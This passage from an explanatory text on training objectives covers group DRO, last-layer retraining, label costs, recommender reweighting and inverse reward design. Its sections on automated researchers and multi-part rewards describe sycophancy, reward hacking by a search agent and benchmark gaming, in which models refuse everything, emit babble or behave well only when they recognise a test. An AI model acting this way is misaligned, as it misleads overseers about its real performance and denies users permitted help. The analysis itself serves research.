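Suppose two groups have losses of 0.2 and 1.5, and $\eta = 0.1$. If these losses stayed fixed, ten visits to each group would move the weights from 50% each to 21% and 79%. In practice, the second group's loss falls as its weight grows, and the weights stop moving once the losses are equal.

On Waterbirds, the dataset of birds pasted onto land and water, group DRO helped most when the network could not fit every training picture. Compared with training on the average loss, it raised accuracy on the worst group from 60.0% to 76.9% for networks trained to completion, from 21.3% to 84.6% with a strong penalty on large weights, and from 6.7% to 86.0% with early stopping. A network that gets every training picture right has almost no loss in any group, so the average loss and the worst group's loss barely differ. Early stopping prevents this near-perfect fit, which is why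 it is useful with group DRO even though it was so harmful with the average loss.

The model's accuracy also drops more from training pictures to new ones when a group is small. To compensate, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of a group with $n_g$ training pictures. At the best setting, $C = 2$, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the largest group. With the strong penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

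Group DRO changes the objective, but when the loss is convex, changing the data can have the same effect. Sagawa and colleagues prove that in this case the group DRO model also has the lowest average loss on some fixed mixture of the groups. In the duck example, the background matches half the time in that mixture. Finding the mixture generally requires solving the group DRO problem first, and for neural networks it may not exist. They give an example with two data points where every choice of weights gives a worst loss of 1.0, while group DRO achieves 0.6. In their experiments, weighting each group by its rarity came close to group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%). On a task about whether one sentence contradicts another, the same weighting scored 64.8%, below both group DRO (77.7%) and ordinary training (66.4%).

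### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier is a softmax regression on features that the earlier layers compute. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, suspected that networks trained on Waterbirds had learned good features for birds but gave too much weight to the background. They tested this by replacing the backgrounds in test images with plain grey. One network's accuracy on its worst group rose from 73.8% with the original backgrounds to 93.7% with grey ones. Even for a network trained only on birds in their usual settings, it rose from 38.4% to 94%.

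Their remedy is to train a network in the ordinary way, discard its last layer, and fit a new one on a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. They compared it with several alternatives on Waterbirds:

| Method | Where it uses group labels | Worst group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Nowhere | 74.9% | 98.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation pictures | 86.7% | 93.3% |
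| Ordinary training on a balanced subset | Training and validation pictures | 89.1% | not given |
| Group DRO | Training and validation pictures | 91.4% | 93.5% |
| New last layer on balanced data | Validation pictures | 92.9% | 94.2% |

Ordinary training does much better here than in the runs by Sagawa and colleagues, probably because of different tuning, so the 1.5-point gap between the last two rows means little. The difference in training time is clearer, since fitting a last layer takes minutes, while group DRO trains the whole network, usually several times.

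The new layer minimises the same cross-entropy loss as the old one, but on a different mix of pictures. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of rare to common groups in both stages of training, and found that a new last layer clearly helped only when its data were better balanced than the original training set. Earlier reports that it helped even on equally unbalanced data seem to have involved hidden balancing, such as equalising the classes.

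Retraining only the last layer can't supply features that the network lacks, and it may not remove reliance on unwanted ones. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) applied the method to photographs of skin lesions, some of which show a patch that acts as a shortcut. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without one fell significantly, and overall accuracy fell slightly. The network also still relied mostly on texture after Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a new last layer on the repainted ImageNet pictures. It classified images by shape rather than texture 34% of the time, up from 21%, whereas training the whole network on those pictures gives 81%.

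### What group labels cost

To use these methods, someone has to suspect the shortcut, define the groups and label the pictures. Group DRO needs a gender label for all 162,770 training pictures in the celebrity dataset. A new last layer needs labels only for a held-out set, but finding even a modest number of rare cases can take a lot of work. Measuring an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of 3 points takes about 100 pictures from the group. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training pictures, so at that rate an annotator would have to look through about 8,600 pictures to find 100.

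Some methods guess the groups instead. Just Train Twice treats the first network's mistakes as likely members of rare groups and gives them more weight when training a second network. It still uses group labels in the validation data to choose its settings. Its worst-group accuracy on the celebrity pictures falls from 81.1% to 40.6% without those labels, according to *SAGE* (2026). Ordinary training scored 46.9% in tests by Kirichenko and colleagues.

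Results vary widely among methods that use no group labels. On Waterbirds, *SAGE* lists one such method, DISC, at 88.7%, slightly above Just Train Twice with labelled validation pictures. On the same dataset, *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 64.9% for ordinary training, 73.1% for a method that concentrates on the examples with the highest loss, and 79.1% for one that learns from a biased network's failures. When the background matched the bird in every training picture, these three scores fell to 46.4%, 58.0% and 61.5%.

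Relying on mistakes can give extra weight to mislabelled pictures. One method that Hill and colleagues examine weights each held-out picture by $\exp(-\gamma p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the first network gave to the recorded label. With $\gamma = 4$, a picture with a probability of 10% counts 30 times as much as one with 95%. The formula doesn't distinguish between a low-probability picture of a duck on a lawn and one of a pigeon that someone labelled a duck.

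Poor labels can also reduce performance. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) reports that several methods scored lower with automatically generated group labels than with true ones. Some validation sets in that study had only two pictures per rare group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is a poor basis for choosing between models.

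### Free data or a free objective

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, compared the two kinds of remedy directly. They set AI agents to work on reducing sycophancy, here meaning that a model gives way to a user's mistaken belief, in Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and saw its score on several benchmarks. The score is the share of the safety headroom closed, meaning the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agents ran under four sets of rules:

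| What the agents could change | Headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Public data, used as it stands | 6.0% |
| Any data, including text they generated | 4.5% |
| Any data, plus a KL term in the loss | 18.7% |
| Data, objective and other interventions | 26.4% |

In the first two rows, the objective was log loss on example answers, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The KL term in the third row penalises differences between the model's output probabilities and those of a frozen copy of itself. Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective matters more than the data, at least in this case.

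The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring. The overall score is a geometric mean, so a low result on one benchmark can hold it down. When the data could be changed but the objective was fixed, the best method closed 37.0% of the headroom on one benchmark and 1.1% on another. With no restrictions, the figures were 67.7% and 33.3%. Across these two benchmarks, the geometric mean rises about sevenfold, from 6.4% to 47.5%, while the ordinary average rises less than threefold, from 19% to 50.5%.

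Another oddity is that the second row scores lower than the first. Agents with free choice of data could presumably have used the public data too, so their best possible result can't be worse. The lower score must come from the search or from chance, and each row is a single run. The scores therefore measure what these agents found rather than the most that changing the data can achieve.

Chen and colleagues also claim that supervised fine-tuning cannot express what the KL term adds, whatever the data. That is too strong for at least one common form of the term. Minimising the KL divergence from the frozen copy's probabilities to the model's is equivalent to minimising log loss on unlimited answers sampled from the frozen copy, because the two losses differ only by the copy's entropy. Agents with free data were allowed to sample such answers. The KL term may have worked better because it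 uses all of the copy's probabilities at once, which matters when training lasts only 30 minutes. The final rise, from 18.7% to 26.4%, came mainly from shifting the frozen copy's internal states away from sycophancy, which Chen and colleagues describe as a better teacher rather than a different objective.

Another of their experiments points the other way. They had Claude Sonnet 5 improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on ten kinds of failure, and allowed it to change only the training data. With about 2,400 examples, the early version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model, which had received Anthropic's full training. The early version had already received some alignment training, and the search optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the 65%. Still, better data could help a good deal even with the training method fixed. The sycophancy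 result is best read as a case study of one failure in a small model with a short training budget, which is also how Chen and colleagues read it. They didn't test those four runs on benchmarks the agents hadn't been optimising.

### Objectives with several parts

Real objectives often combine several measures, so designers have to decide how much of one to give up for another. In a weighted sum, the weights act as exchange rates. In the three-video example, a satisfied viewer was worth six minutes of viewing. Designers can instead set a limit on one measure, which matters only when a model is about to break it. A divergence budget and the targets for Meta's Variance Reduction System are both limits of this kind.

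When a reward adds up separate scores, a system can make up for failing the hard part by collecting easy points. Suppose a search agent earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0.2 for each of four good habits, such as citing a source and using the right format. If it tries hard on a difficult question, it is right 30% of the time and shows two of the habits, for an average of 0.7 points. If it shows all four habits but never answers correctly, it gets 0.8.

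*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, reports a similar collapse in a search agent with a five-part reward. The fix was to make the reward depend on correctness. In the example above, rewarding habits only when the answer is right gives the honest attempt 0.42 points and the empty routine none. Removing the behaviour rewards entirely also failed, because the agent then made needless tool calls. Verma also describes a run in which reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

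If an agent is almost never right, gating gives almost every attempt zero reward, so training has almost nothing to reinforce. Gating also makes the whole reward depend on the correctness check, so an agent that can fool the check collects every other part of the reward as well.

Chen and colleagues' geometric mean has a similar effect, since the score is zero if any one benchmark stays at its starting level. This was too harsh with ten failures to fix, so they averaged only over the failures that improved and multiplied the result by the fraction that improved. Under this rule, closing all the headroom on one failure scores 10%, while closing a fifth of it on all ten scores 20%.

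Each part of such a score is a proxy that a model can exploit separately. A model can look safe by refusing everything, and this raised scores when agents optimised a single benchmark of harmful requests. On one benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the headroom, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. Among those that failed, compliance with harmless requests fell as low as 6%. A model can also produce babble, which a judge rates as harmless, or behave well only when it recognises a test. Chen and colleagues added a check for each of these exploits, but their checks cover only the exploits they thought of. Their test for babble flags replies with fewer than three words or too many repeated ones, so sufficiently varied nonsense would presumably pass.

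### Editors' shares on a news page

Kruse, Shimizu and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift*, add an editorial goal to a news recommender without retraining it, much as the rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge reordered posts after the platform had chosen them. The editors state what share of recommendations each category should have. The method, called NAILS, multiplies the model's probability for each article by

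$$\frac{\text{target share of its category}}{\text{current share of its category}}$$

and rescales the results for each reader. This is the weight $v(z)$ from the start of the section, applied to predictions instead of training examples.

Suppose crime makes up 30% of the recommendations and editors want 18%, while politics makes up 10% and they want 22%. The factors are 0.6 for crime and 2.2 for politics, and sport keeps its 60%. If a reader's probabilities are 50% for crime, 20% for politics and 30% for sport, they become 29%, 42% and 29%, so politics moves to the top. If another reader's probabilities start at 90% for crime and 2% for politics, crime stays on top with 81%.

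In NAILS, a mixing weight between 0 and 1 sets how far the recommender moves from the original probabilities to the adjusted ones. Kruse and colleagues tried a range of weights on records from the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet, using KL divergence to measure the mismatch between each reader's top ten articles and the editors' shares. The mismatch fell only from 3.80 to 3.42, at a weight of 0.7, and then rose slightly. An older method that builds each list to match the target reached 0.50. But NAILS isn't really meant to match every reader's list, and it came closer than the older method to the editors' shares when all readers' recommendations were combined. Aiming for the editors' shares also slightly improved click prediction, while aiming for equal shares of every category generally made it worse.

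These tests used past records, so they can't show how readers would respond. The category shares can also be exploited, because the recommender still ranks by predicted clicks within each category. Editors who ask for more political news will get the political stories with the most clickable headlines.

### Treating the objective as evidence

All these remedies still end with a criterion that the system takes at face value. Inverse reward design instead treats the criterion as a clue. Its designers chose it with certain situations in mind, and the system asks which goals would have led them to choose it:

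$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{stated objective}) \propto P(\text{stated objective} \mid \text{goal, situations considered}) \times P(\text{goal}).$$

Suppose a video site's owners have looked only at videos with honest thumbnails, and they tell a machine to maximise clicks. Before the instruction, the machine assigns a 25% probability to the owners wanting clicks for their own sake and 75% to their wanting satisfied viewers. Owners who want clicks would certainly ask for clicks, while owners who want satisfied viewers would ask for them 80% of the time, because clicks are a good guide to satisfaction when thumbnails are honest. After the instruction, the probabilities become 29% and 71%.

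The machine then chooses between the scandal video (18 clicks and 4 glad viewers per 100) and the tap tutorial (12 and 9). If it counts a click under one goal as equal to a glad viewer under the other, the scandal video has an expected value of $0.29 \times 18 + 0.71 \times 4$, or about 8.1, and the tutorial about 9.9. It therefore shows the tutorial, although its instructions favour the scandal video. Owners who want satisfied viewers might look at misleading thumbnails and still say "clicks" only 5% of the time. If the owners had done this, the machine would assign an 87% probability to their having meant it.

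More click records wouldn't change these probabilities, because viewers click the same way whatever the owners want. Evidence about the goal has to come from the owners. In an assistance game, a person and a machine share the same payoff, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine can gain by asking or by accepting correction. If the machine here asked the owners and got a truthful answer, there is a 29% chance that the answer would lead it to show the scandal video. Otherwise it would show the tutorial. The expected value is about 11.6, so asking is worth up to 1.8 points. A machine already certain of the goal would gain nothing by asking, which is roughly Russell's case for keeping machines uncertain.

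### When the model of people is wrong

The 80% in that example is an assumption about how owners choose their words. If the machine wrongly treats the owners as having considered misleading thumbnails, it uses 5% instead and shows the scandal video. The problem also returns if the owners' real goal is not among the machine's hypotheses. Owners who want to protect public debate fit neither hypothesis, but the machine still assigns all its probability to those two.

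Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied this problem with a robot arm that learns from being pushed. In their example, a person pushes the arm away because it is too close to her. The robot's possible goals include distance from the table but not distance from people. The push also happens to lower the arm, so the robot infers that she wants it nearer the table. Tracking uncertainty doesn't help, because the robot is uncertain only about which of its hypotheses is right. More such pushes would make it more confident, just as White's misspecified models settle on the closest wrong answer.

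Their remedy is to check whether the push makes sense as a way of achieving what the robot thinks it was for. If $u$ is the actual push, $u^*$ the gentlest push with the same effect on the features the robot knows about, and $k$ the number of dimensions in which a person can push, they estimate

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\right)}.$$

Suppose $k = 1$ and, using invented forces, a person lowers the arm with a push of 1.1 when a push of 1 would have lowered it just as far. The estimate is then 2.4. If she lowers it by the same amount with a mostly sideways push of 5, the estimate is 0.02. This low value suggests that she was trying to do something else, so the robot changes its goal very little.

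Twelve people corrected a real robot arm as it carried a cup, and the estimates were significantly higher when the robot's model included the feature they were correcting. Corrections to a feature outside the model still changed the known features, enough to mislead a robot that treated every correction as relevant. In a further user study, the new method reduced this unintended learning.

The method stops the robot from learning the wrong lesson but doesn't teach it the right one, so the arm may stay too close. It can also fail when a goal the robot doesn't know about calls for the same push as one it does. If a person pushes the arm down so that she can see over it, her push is also an efficient way to move it towards the table, so the robot will infer that she wants it closer to the table.
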